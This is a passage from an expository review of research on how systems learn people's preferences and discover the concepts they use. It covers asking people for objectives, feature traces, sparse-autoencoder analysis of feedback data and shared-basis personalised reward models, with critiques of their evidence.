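The test can also give false alarms. Participants who tried to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt, even though distance from the table was on the robot's list of features. Adding features makes false alarms rarer but lets more real gaps go unnoticed, because a long list can explain almost any demonstration. The pooled list of everyone's concepts had the same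 weakness.

Ben's case shows how closely a missing feature can resemble noise. If the features are normally distributed, his sightlines can be written as $z = 0.8x + 0.6e$, where $e$ is unrelated to lighting. With only $x$ as input, a system cannot distinguish Ben from someone who values lighting and makes random errors of that size. Showing each pair of squares twice would distinguish them, because Ben would give the same answer both times, while the person who makes fresh errors each time would do so only about 72% of the time. Real people are less consistent than Ben, but if someone's earlier answers predict their later ones much better than the system does, the system is probably missing something.

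Repeated demonstrations do not help when a person cares about a feature but neglects it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own $\beta_i$ for how much attention the person pays to it. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and the feature's weight affects behaviour, so if someone pays no attention to the laptop, every weight on it fits their behaviour equally well. Ana's zero weight on the market was ambiguous in the same way. People tend to hold steady the things they are attending to, so the paper's robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asks about those.

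People do not reliably demonstrate everything that matters in a task, even when they have just been told what matters. In a study with a real robot arm, researchers told 12 participants in advance about four aims, including keeping a mug away from a laptop and from people. Extra demonstrations improved what the robot learned only when the robot first named the feature it was unsure about. The gain was small, at 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best possible behaviour. Without any guidance, the extra demonstrations made the robot's results worse by 0.018.

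But the robot can ask only about features on its list, and Merker and colleagues first shorten that list by asking a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary. In their simulations, this sensibly removed a fork and an apple, but it would probably also remove a personal feature such as the memory of a market. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to revise a robot's features after a spoken or typed complaint. The paper acknowledges that the model's common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. All 12 participants had to teach preferences that the researchers had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the study could not show how well the method would work for someone like Chen.

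## How can a system find out which concepts a person uses?

A system that has detected a gap in its list of features still has to fill it. A planner who suspects that Chen's choices are not noise could ask Chen what matters, have Chen demonstrate it with examples, search a large record of choices for it, or describe Chen's preferences in words and invite corrections. These methods ask different things of people and tend to fail in different ways:

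| Method | What the person does | What the system gets | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Names what matters | Concepts in the person's own words | People leave things out |
| Teaching | Gives examples in order | A feature it can measure in new cases | Some concepts are hard to demonstrate |
| Discovery from choices | Chooses as usual | Features that predict choices | The options may never differ on the feature |
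| Description in words | Corrects a draft | A profile that people can read and edit | People may accept concepts that are not theirs |

### Asking people what matters

The simplest method is to ask people for a list. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested how complete such lists are. Business students were asked to imagine choosing a business school and to write down every objective relevant to them. They then read a master list of 28 objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of these they had already written down. The 62 students who filled in the forms correctly had written 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked 13.6, of which they had thought of 6.0 themselves and recognised 7.6 only when they saw them.

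When the students ranked their objectives, 71% had left at least one of their top five off their initial lists, and 10% had left off the most important one. All the students had recently made this decision in real life. Across three studies, Bond and colleagues found that people omitted nearly half of the objectives they later called relevant, and considered the omitted ones almost as important as those they had listed.

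A master list may also exaggerate the problem, because ticking a box is easy and few people would call "personal growth potential" irrelevant. The rankings suggest that the students tended to remember the objectives that mattered most to them. If importance had not affected recall, about 2.8 of their top five objectives would have been ones they had only recognised, but the actual figure was 1.4. An unaided list is therefore better than a random sample of someone's concerns, but it is still a poor basis for concluding that missing objectives have zero weight.

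Better questions help people name more of their objectives. A later paper, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), traced the omissions to people not thinking broadly enough about the kinds of objective they might have, and not deeply enough about each kind. People listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when the researchers gave them the names of categories, or warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Giving them sample objectives helped less. But somebody has to think of the categories, and a planner who had never heard of the market might not include history. Even the researchers' master list of 28 objectives, compiled with help from former students, lacked some that a few participants had written down.

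In the 1950s, the psychologist George Kelly devised a way of asking that needs no such list. In his repertory grid, the interviewer picks three items and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. Kelly's items were usually people in someone's life, and an answer might be that two are warm and the third is distant. The interviewer repeats this with other sets of three until no new contrasts appear. The person then rates every item on every contrast, which produces the grid. Asked about the three designs for the square, Ana might say that only A has somewhere to sit. Chen might say that A and B could be in any city, while C belongs where it is.

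The comparison can prompt Chen to mention something that a request for "criteria" might not, and to describe it in Chen's own words. But people can also name differences that they do not care about, such as the height of the lamps, so a planner would still need people's choices to estimate the weights. The result also depends on which designs are included. Without design C, the contrast that matters to Chen might never come up. Ten designs make 120 sets of three, too many for most people to sit through, so the interviewer has to choose which sets to show.

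### Teaching a feature by example

Even if Chen says that a square should "belong", a computer cannot yet score a new design for belonging. Robotics researchers have tried to solve this problem by having people demonstrate a feature directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced these demonstrations, called feature traces. They gave the robot arm a way to ask for help when it recognised an unexplained push, which it had previously done nothing about.

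Suppose that someone pushes the arm away from a laptop, and that distance from laptops is not among the robot's features. The robot finds that its features explain the push badly and asks for traces. To give one, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is absent. The person repeats this in several directions. A small neural network then learns a number $\phi(s)$ between 0 and 1 for each position $s$, so that earlier positions in a trace get higher values than later ones. The formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model again, with positions in place of options and the feature in place of the score:

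$$P(s \text{ has more of the feature than } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

The training also encourages all the traces to start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and adjusts that weight using the push it could not explain.

Each trace contains a lot of information because every pair of positions in it is a comparison. The average trace in the experiments had 39 positions, which make 741 pairs, so ten traces give more than 7,000 pairs. These pairs are far from independent, but they help explain how so few demonstrations could be enough. A demonstration of the whole task, by contrast, does not separate what matters from how much it matters.

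Bobu and colleagues tested the method on other people in a simulator because of the pandemic. After some practice, 12 participants gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, distance from a laptop, and a person's need for space, which was greater in front than at the sides. The features they taught were much closer in accuracy to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Reward models that used these features were also more accurate than a network that learned the whole reward from an expert's demonstrations. A longer paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), extended the method to robots that start with no features. The method still usually beat learning from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features.

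The participants in the first study all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them which features to teach. So the study shows that people can teach a concept when they know exactly what it is, which is easier than working out what their own concept is. The researchers also doubted that people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Chen could rank photographs of squares by how much of their past they keep. But if the network's inputs were only the positions of trees and lamps, it could at best learn something that happened to correlate with keeping the past, such as having few trees. This is the same mistake as with Ben's lighting, but it affects the feature instead of the weight.

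People can also teach a system by explaining their choices. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, which one they preferred on each feature, such as colour or smell, and which features had mattered to their choice. The method assumes that people mention every relevant feature, so it treats the rest as irrelevant to that choice. It then generates new comparisons by swapping the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and recording the same preference. If someone mentions two of the six features, the other four can be swapped in 15 different combinations, so one answer can yield up to 15 more comparisons.

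In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, these answers produced more accurate reward models than choices alone, especially when few features mattered. The people who gave explanations did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration. However, groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

However, Peng and colleagues gave participants rules for calculating how tasty each mushroom was, so the participants knew which features mattered. People who judge by their own standards can forget some, as the business students did. Suppose Ana chooses design A over B and mentions only the shade. The method would move the benches from A to B and record that she still prefers A, even though A would no longer have anywhere to sit. It would take her silence about seating as evidence that she does not care about it. The method also uses a fixed list of features, so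 it can identify which ones Ana uses but cannot add Chen's to the list.

### Finding features in a record of choices

Asking and teaching both take up people's time. Many systems already have large records of choices, and researchers might be able to extract people's concepts from these instead. The driving study in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* did this by learning an extra feature for each of 15 drivers from 100 choices the driver made between simulated manoeuvres. The extra feature improved predictions of 75 further choices by 2% to 21% for everyone except the driver whose choices the hand-written features had predicted best. But the new feature was an unnamed function, and the researchers had to plot its values to guess what it represented.

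In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method that also names the features, and applied it to seven collections of people's choices between answers. Reddit users wrote the answers in one collection, and chatbots wrote the rest. The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then subtracts the embedding of answer B from that of answer A, which records how the two differ in a form that people can't read.

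To make the differences readable, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. It is sparse if most entries in the code are zero. In this case,

$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings, each $d_j$ is a fixed pattern of difference that the network learns, and $z_j$ is how strongly this pair shows it. Only about four of the 32 values of $z_j$ are non-zero for a typical pair. The network therefore does best with patterns that recur in many pairs, such as one answer having emojis and the other not.

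A language model then looks at five pairs that show a pattern strongly and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies this description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the description if the results do not match the values of $z_j$. Finally, they estimate how each named feature affects people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

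Here $\ell$ is the difference in length, which the researchers include because people often prefer longer answers. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the effect of feature $j$ after controlling for length.

The method uses people's choices only at this last step. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, which concern features that vary between the answers in a pair, from expressed preferences, which concern features that predict what people chose. If two options have the same amount of a feature, that feature does not affect the difference between their scores, whatever its weight. If the city showed Chen only pairs of designs that both cleared the market site, no number of choices would reveal that the market matters to Chen.

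Two of the collections show that people with the same concerns could end up expressing different ones depending on who makes the options. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to talk with chatbots about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers that reflected diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice.

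### How much do the discovered features explain?

The features predict choices fairly well. Movva and colleagues found that the features' accuracy averaged 0.672 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model whose workings people can't interpret. By their calculation, the features achieve 67% of that model's improvement over guessing.

It is harder to tell whether these are the features people had in mind. Some Community Alignment participants had written down why they preferred an answer, and the method had not used these explanations. A language model compared 5,000 of them with the roughly four features active in each pair of answers, and 60.4% matched at least one. When it compared them with four features chosen at random from the inactive ones, 33.3% matched. The difference is good evidence that the method finds some of people's reasons. But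 since a third of explanations matched inactive features, some of the matches with active features were probably due to chance too, and two fifths of explanations matched no active feature. People are also unreliable about their own reasons, so a mismatch may mean that the explanation is wrong.

An accurately named feature can still be misleading about what people value. In Community Alignment, participants were 34 percentage points less likely to choose answers that emphasised sustainability. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what people had asked. The participants' politics also suggest that they were not indifferent to the environment, since 75% described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise answers about sustainability even when someone wanted to know about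 it.

A named feature makes such a problem easier to find. In choices from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, the strongest effect was a dislike of refusals, including correct refusals of harmful requests. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs that showed this most strongly. A reward model trained on the altered data answered 46.2% of a set of safety questions correctly, while one trained on the original data answered 8.9% correctly and guessing would get 25%. The change did not make the model worse on other subjects.

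The same features can also describe individuals. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied between participants in Community Alignment. The preference between paragraphs and bulleted lists varied by far the most. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each person their own weight on this one feature, based on up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small partly because the researchers chose to personalise only a harmless formatting feature, and not political ones.

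This personalises the weights but not the features. A concept that only Chen uses would be among the 32 features only if answers often differed on it. The researchers tried longer lists, but the features became more repetitive and predictions barely improved. However, that improvement was averaged over thousands of choices, so a longer list could have helped a few unusual people a great deal while hardly changing the average.

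### Descriptions that people can correct

If a system can put its guesses about someone into words, that person can correct them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) first ask a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, then have it condense the reasons into a short list of named dimensions. For films, the ten dimensions include emotional depth, action intensity and humour. The model also rates every option on each dimension.

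About 900 people took part in two experiments, one on films and one on moral dilemmas. Each person made 20 choices. Each experiment had three groups, and two of them also saw three guesses about their preferences after every choice. One of these two groups could keep or remove each guess, while the other could change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

Even without corrections, the named dimensions predicted choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Corrections helped less consistently. Keeping or removing guesses added 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films, while adjusting their strength added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Yet participants in all four groups preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, even where the corrections had not improved predictions.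 People's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

Participants' approval is also weak evidence that the concepts are their own. The model describes a film with emotional depth as having both "rich character development and emotional resonance". Someone who likes films that make them cry but doesn't care about character development can raise or lower the guess about emotional depth, but cannot split the concept in two. Participants also began with five practice rounds of applying the dimensions, with immediate feedback on whether they were correct. This made the task easier to understand, but taught them to use the words as the model did. If Ana and Ben each had the same training on "welcoming", they would probably agree about it afterwards, and the planner would never learn that they used to mean different things.

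A description can instead start from one person's choices. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) have a language model guess why a user preferred one answer to another. They keep the guesses that led the model to predict choices correctly, and use them to write a short description of the user, called a persona. They then add a few of the user's most informative past choices as examples. The method needs no list of dimensions, so the persona could in principle mention something as unusual as Chen's concern.

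To check the personas, the researchers compared them with one or two sentences that PRISM participants had written about what they wanted from a chatbot. A language model rated 56.1% of the personas from the largest model as strong matches for what the same user had written, compared with 46% to 47% of random pairings. Many of the personas seem too general to tell people apart. When the researchers sorted personas from another collection into groups, the larger groups had names such as "Structured Information" and "Accuracy and Precision".

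The largest model's predictions also improved with the examples but not with the personas. On choices from Chatbot Arena, an earlier name for LMArena, it was right 56.7% of the time with no information about the user, 53.7% with the persona alone, and 62.0% with the examples alone. Using both also gave 62.0%, which suggests that a fluent description of someone's tastes can add nothing to a handful of their choices. These figures have margins of error of about four points, and personas did help a smaller model when the researchers improved the instructions for writing them.

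In all three of these methods, a language model decides how the words apply to new cases or whether they match what a person wrote. A more direct test would ask the person to apply the words. The system could describe one of Chen's concerns as "respect for heritage", show Chen ten unfamiliar squares, and ask which of them have it. If Chen's answers differed from the model's, the model would be using the phrase for a different concept from Chen's, even though Chen had not objected to the wording.

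### Criteria that change along the way

All these methods are easier to use when people have settled concepts, but people often work out what they are looking for as they examine examples. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for people who use language models to score texts, notes that many such tools require users to state their criteria in advance. In practice, users discover and revise their criteria as they read the results, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. The new tool therefore derives criteria from the texts by comparing those that received the same score with those that received different ones. This resembles Kelly's use of sets of three.

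The concepts a person uses may change less than the ratings they give. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds, which the participants did not know in advance. Their overall ratings of it, from 0 to 10, were only moderately consistent, and one person's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points for the change to be confidently distinguished from noise. But the weights they gave to eight criteria, such as originality and feasibility, stayed much the same.

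We would expect this if people keep their weights $w_{ik}$ in the personal-feature formula but apply the criteria differently each time, so that $f_{ik}(x)$, the amount of the feature that a person sees in an option, changes. Participants' ratings of the idea's clarity agreed poorly between rounds (0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), while their ratings of its originality agreed better (0.60), though these estimates are imprecise. The study is not evidence that people's lists of criteria stay the same, because the researchers supplied the eight criteria and a participant who came to care about a ninth could not have reported it.

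Zhang and colleagues also used the first round of ratings to tune a system that selected ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the change in people's ratings of the repeated idea. This correction is uncertain, because the average rise of 0.44 points on that idea could have been due to chance. But the example shows how a developer could mistake a change in how people rate ideas for an improvement in the system.

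Asking people for their criteria can also change those criteria. If an interviewer asks Ana to contrast the three designs, she may notice the old gate and start to care about it. It therefore makes sense to ask residents for their criteria both before and after they see the designs, and to let them reconsider the first designs they judged.

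## Can one shared set of features with personal weights serve everyone?

Asking, teaching and correcting all take effort from the person whose concepts the system is meant to learn. Developers who want to personalise a system for thousands of users usually reduce that effort by learning one set of features from everybody's choices and then estimating only a few weights for each person. This design, called a shared basis, uses the shared-feature formula, but a computer finds the features. If it works, nobody has to name or demonstrate anything, and a new user needs to make only a few choices.

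### One map for everybody

Psychologists had a version of this long before chatbots. In 1970, J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published INDSCAL, short for individual differences scaling. Participants say how different various pairs of things seem to them, and INDSCAL places the things on a map whose distances match the answers. Everyone gets the same map, but each person stretches or shrinks its axes. The distance that person $i$ sees between things $j$ and $k$ is

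$$d_{jk}^{(i)}=\sqrt{\sum_t w_{it}\,(x_{jt}-x_{kt})^2}$$

where $x_{jt}$ is the position of thing $j$ on axis $t$, and $w_{it}$ is the person's weight on that axis, which cannot be negative.

Suppose the axes are shade and lighting, with design A at (3, 1), B at (1, 3) and C at (1, 1). If Ana gives shade a weight of 4 and lighting a weight of 1, she sees A as 4 units from C and B as 2, so she will say that B and C are more alike. Ben, with the weights reversed, will say that A and C are more alike, and the same map accounts for both answers.

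Unlike its successors, INDSCAL also allows only one set of axes to fit everyone's answers, provided people's weights differ enough. This is because stretching a map along one axis turns a circle into an ellipse that points along that axis, and no stretching along the diagonals would produce the same ellipse. Since no other axes would fit, an analyst has some reason to think these correspond to something in how people judge.

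### Learning the features and the weights together

In 2025, three groups proposed nearly the same design for language models. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapted it from recommender systems, which use many people's ratings to fill in the ones that each person has not given. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Barreto and colleagues, who call theirs a reward-feature model, arrived at it at about the same time. In all three, user $u$'s score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ has the form

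$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top}\, V\, w_u$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the embedding of the question and answer. The matrix $V$ has one column for each feature, and multiplying by it reduces the embedding to a short list of feature values, perhaps eight. Only the weights $w_u$ differ between users. Training fits $V$ and all users' weights together from the recorded choices.

When a new user arrives, the system keeps $V$ fixed and estimates only the weights. If $\Delta_s$ is the difference in feature values between the answer the user chose in comparison $s$ and the one they rejected, the system looks for the $w$ that minimises

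$$\sum_s \log\left(1+e^{-w^{\top}\Delta_s}\right)$$

This is logistic regression, a standard problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. Suppose the features are shade and lighting, and a newcomer picks A over C 88% of the time and A over B 73% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 88% means a gap of 2 between the scores. Since A has two more units of shade than C and the same lighting, the weight on shade is 1. A choice rate of 73% means a gap of 1. B has two fewer units of shade than A but two more of lighting, so the weight on lighting is 0.5, and the newcomer judges squares as Ana does.

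Real users do not answer often enough to give such exact percentages. After ten comparisons between designs like A and C, the standard error of the weight on shade would be about 0.5, half the weight. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore choose each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty. In their tests on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Barreto and colleagues found that about 30 comparisons were enough to adapt to simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features, such as an answer's length or number of adverbs.

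### Is a learned axis anybody's concept?

It is tempting to read the columns of $V$ as a population's concepts and $w_u$ as one person's values. The choices do not support this reading, because many different pairs of $V$ and $w_u$ fit them equally well. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$V w_u = (VR)(R^{-1}w_u)$$

so replacing $V$ with $VR$ and every $w_u$ with $R^{-1}w_u$ leaves every score unchanged. In the square, one could replace shade and lighting with their total and their difference (shade minus lighting):

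| | Shade | Lighting | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's weights | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ben's weights | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Design A has a total of 4 and a difference of 2, so Ana's score for it is still 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. The other scores also stay the same. But in the first two columns the two people disagree about both features, while in the last two they agree completely about one feature and have opposite tastes on the other. No record of choices could be evidence for one description over the other. Enough data can identify each person's scores, but not the separate features or their weights.

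An analyst can make the axes unique by convention, for instance by starting with the direction in which people's weights vary most. In the square example, the first axis would be shade minus lighting, because Ana and Ben differ in no other way, though neither of them thinks about squares in those terms. Such a convention can usefully identify the main disagreement in a population, but the people who disagree may not have a concept for it.

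Bose and colleagues restrict the choice of axes by requiring each person's weights to be positive or zero and to add up to 1. This rules out many alternative axes, but it rules out all of them only if some people have extreme weights. The restriction can also require more features, because the model has to represent liking something and disliking it as separate features. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users who had opposite tastes in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. With one feature, the restricted model predicted 51% of choices, hardly better than guessing, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. The restricted model needed a second feature to do as well.

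Naming the axes does not solve the problem. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label theirs, and some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched traits they had given their simulated users. With real people, though, nobody knows the right labels in advance. Eldagla and colleagues instead started with named qualities, such as confidence. For each one, they had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in that quality, and used the average difference between the embeddings as its direction. When they repeated this for six qualities with a different model and the same instructions, the two models' directions agreed only moderately, averaging 0.67 on a scale where 1 is the same direction and −1 the opposite one. The figure for "repetition" was −0.25, so an answer that counts as more repetitive by one model's examples could count as less repetitive by the other's.

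### Who has to be in the data?

For predicting choices, the meaning of each axis matters less than whether the features together cover what people care about. This depends on whose choices the developer collected. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's error on the whole population can exceed its error on the training data. When there are many raters, the limit is roughly proportional to

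$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{A}{n}+B\right)}$$

where $m$ is the number of people, $n$ is the number of comparisons from each, $A$ is how much the error varies within one person's comparisons, and $B$ is how much the average error varies between people. More comparisons from each person shrink only the term $A/n$. Even with endless comparisons, $B/m$ remains, and only more people can reduce it. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when each one comes from a different person.

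Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks how much users must differ for a system's total regret to stay bounded. Regret is the gap, in a user's own scores, between the answer that user would score highest and the one the system ranks highest for them. According to Kang's theorem, total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if the users' weights together span every direction that can change some user's best answer. Otherwise, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

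The spread of weights in the data affects which features the system can learn. If $V$ has columns for shade, lighting and the memory of the market, but everyone in the data is like Ana or Ben and gives memory a weight of zero, every score is the same whatever the third column contains. The model therefore fits equally well with any values in that column. When Chen arrives, the system keeps $V$ fixed and estimates only Chen's weights, on columns that probably do not include Chen's concept. So the system will not learn a concept held only by people who are absent from the data, except by luck. Kang's theorem concerns a fixed group of users, but the same algebra applies to newcomers.

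The theorem also assumes that a shared set of features exists and that each person's scores are an exact weighted sum of them. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, make a similar assumption about tasks and say that it is not restrictive, because each task's own reward could count as a feature. In the same way, the pooled list was trivially true because it could include "Ana's score", "Ben's score" and "Chen's score". Such a list needs as many features as there are people and doesn't help predict what the next person will choose. The assumption is informative only when there are far fewer features than people, and Kang's theorem does not establish whether a list that short exists.

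The part of the theorem about insufficient diversity may also be weaker than it looks. Kang assumes that everyone's best answer beats the alternatives by at least a fixed margin, and that the set of possible models is closed and bounded. The paper's result for fixed data sets uses only these assumptions to show that any model that recommends worse answers must also fit people's choices measurably worse. This seems to rule out the case of insufficient diversity. The simulations do not test that case, because they cover only a diverse group of users. The algebra about absent people is more secure because it needs none of these assumptions.

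### Do personal weights improve predictions?

A bug in the code released with the LoRe paper casts doubt on its published results. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM from fewer than four comparisons per person on average, compared with 62.5% for a model with one score for everybody. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could therefore predict people's choices from the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model it started from. They add that, according to private correspondence with the LoRe team, the bug had affected the published accuracies.

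Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on 28 volunteers. The system estimated each volunteer's weights from 15 choices, and the volunteer then made 15 more choices between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version tailored to them. The volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is better evidence, since it comes from people judging answers made for them. However, it doesn't show whether they preferred those answers because they were tailored or because they were better in general. If most of the volunteers liked more detailed answers, for example, a version tailored to one of them would also have pleased most of the others. Comparing each volunteer's version with one tailored to someone else would have distinguished these explanations. The features also came from simulated users, each with two traits from a list of seven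 attributes, so the study could not have discovered a concept that a volunteer had but the simulated users lacked.

Eldagla and colleagues designed their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to measure what the personal part contributes. It splits each person's weights in two:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$$

Everyone shares the weights $\bar w$, and $\delta_u$ is the difference between person $u$'s weights and $\bar w$. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives everyone the same model. If personal weights are useful, this should lower accuracy.

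The personal terms barely affected accuracy. On Community Alignment, with 200 people who had typically made about 225 comparisons each, they lowered it by 0.0007, less than a tenth of a percentage point, with a standard deviation of 0.0019. They gave no reliable gain on PRISM either. The shared part, however, predicted choices on Community Alignment about three percentage points better than the general reward model, even for people whose choices were not in the training data.

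Fitting weights to new users did not help. Predictions were 1.2 points worse than with the population's weights after 5 comparisons, a difference within the noise, and still 0.5 points worse after 50. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) attributes the unreliability of earlier methods to estimating each user's weights separately and as single values, with no measure of uncertainty. Better estimation could prevent the losses from small samples, but it would not produce a gain if the features were the wrong ones.

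Other researchers have also found little benefit. Kang describes the evidence for personalisation as mixed and cites a 2025 paper by Rezk and colleagues. In that paper, models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting answers.

### Perhaps people want much the same things

One possible explanation is that the people in these data sets differ very little. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) seems to support this. In that study, GPT-4o explained each of 18,319 choices between chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. The explanations contained 4,469 different preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The top 21 categories, led by clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, covered more than 89% of the 4,469 preferences.

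That figure is a share of GPT-4o's labels, so it does not measure how much people differ. The raters never explained their choices. Vodrahalli and colleagues showed some of the explanations to 50 other people, who chose "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time. But these people were explaining strangers' choices, and they were shown a list of suggestions.

The researchers also kept only the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data. A concern like Chen's would probably be among the 209 they dropped. The remaining categories are very broad. Clarity alone covers 474 labels, including "situational awareness". Two people who both want clarity could therefore want different things, as Ana and Ben do when they ask for a welcoming square. The study makes it plausible that a short list covers most of what people notice in ordinary chatbot answers, but people could still differ greatly in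 the rest.

The Community Alignment data set also provides direct evidence that people differ somewhat. Movva and colleagues slightly improved predictions on it by personalising a single feature, the preference for paragraphs or bulleted lists. Eldagla and colleagues may have missed an effect of this size because they used only 200 people, all of whom had conversations in English. An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people. If personal weights made the system 30 points more accurate for one person in 200, average accuracy would rise by 0.15 points, which is less than the standard deviation of their result.

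### Perhaps there is too little data

Another explanation is that people do differ, but nobody has collected enough of their choices to show it. This is plausible for PRISM, where Eldagla and colleagues had a median of only 15 test comparisons per person. To check, they altered PRISM's embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. With 15 comparisons per person, their method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so this much data is enough to find a strong, simple difference but might not be enough to find a weak one.

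The explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment. Restricting the analysis to the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons produced no gain, and neither did restricting it to the 37 with at least 250. The data could still include too few people, since more comparisons from the same people lower Barreto and colleagues' limit only up to a point.

### Perhaps the features are missing

The remaining possibility is that people differ on features that weren't available to the system. Eldagla and colleagues took their embeddings from a reward model that gives everyone the same score. Training such a model favours features that predict the average choice, and may discard those that people disagree about. Barreto and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they trained a reward model without distinguishing between raters and then personalised only its last layer, it did no better than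 with no personalisation. When they trained the features on choices labelled by rater, the model predicted about 70% of new users' choices after ten comparisons from each user. Their users were simulated, though, and may have disagreed much more strongly than real people do.

Tests with planted differences cannot show whether the embeddings contain the features on which real people differ. In PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues put the difference into the embeddings. In a second test, with 60 simulated people, they calculated each person's preferences from the embeddings. The method recovered these differences well, predicting people's choices far better with their own weights than with somebody else's, although it matched only about half of the people to the right set of preferences. Both tests show that the method can find a difference that the embeddings contain, but Eldagla and colleagues say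 that their results do not exclude preferences encoded in some other way.

The answers could also be the cause, because no embedding can reveal a person's concern if both answers in every pair treat it the same way. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of answers that differ on what a particular person wants. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them.

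Without information about the user, the best reward model picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Given the user's criteria, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time. So when answers differ on what the individual cares about, knowing that person's criteria in words is enough to close a large gap in accuracy. This fits the idea that missing features explain the poor results elsewhere. But the gap is partly a product of the design, because Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers from the same criteria. Human raters also found the answers that avoided the criteria somewhat less helpful in general, which probably explains part of the reward model's 76%.

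Ma and colleagues also tested several personalised reward models, which often scored lower than general ones. One of them, which places each user at an ideal point among the possible answers, scored between 49% and 51% without any information about the user, no better than guessing, and between 52% and 57% when given the user's earlier posts. The test was hard for such models because they normally learn from a person's earlier choices, and the benchmark has only one question per user. For the same reason, the benchmark cannot show whether a person's criteria stay the same from one question to the next, which any fixed set of personal weights would require.

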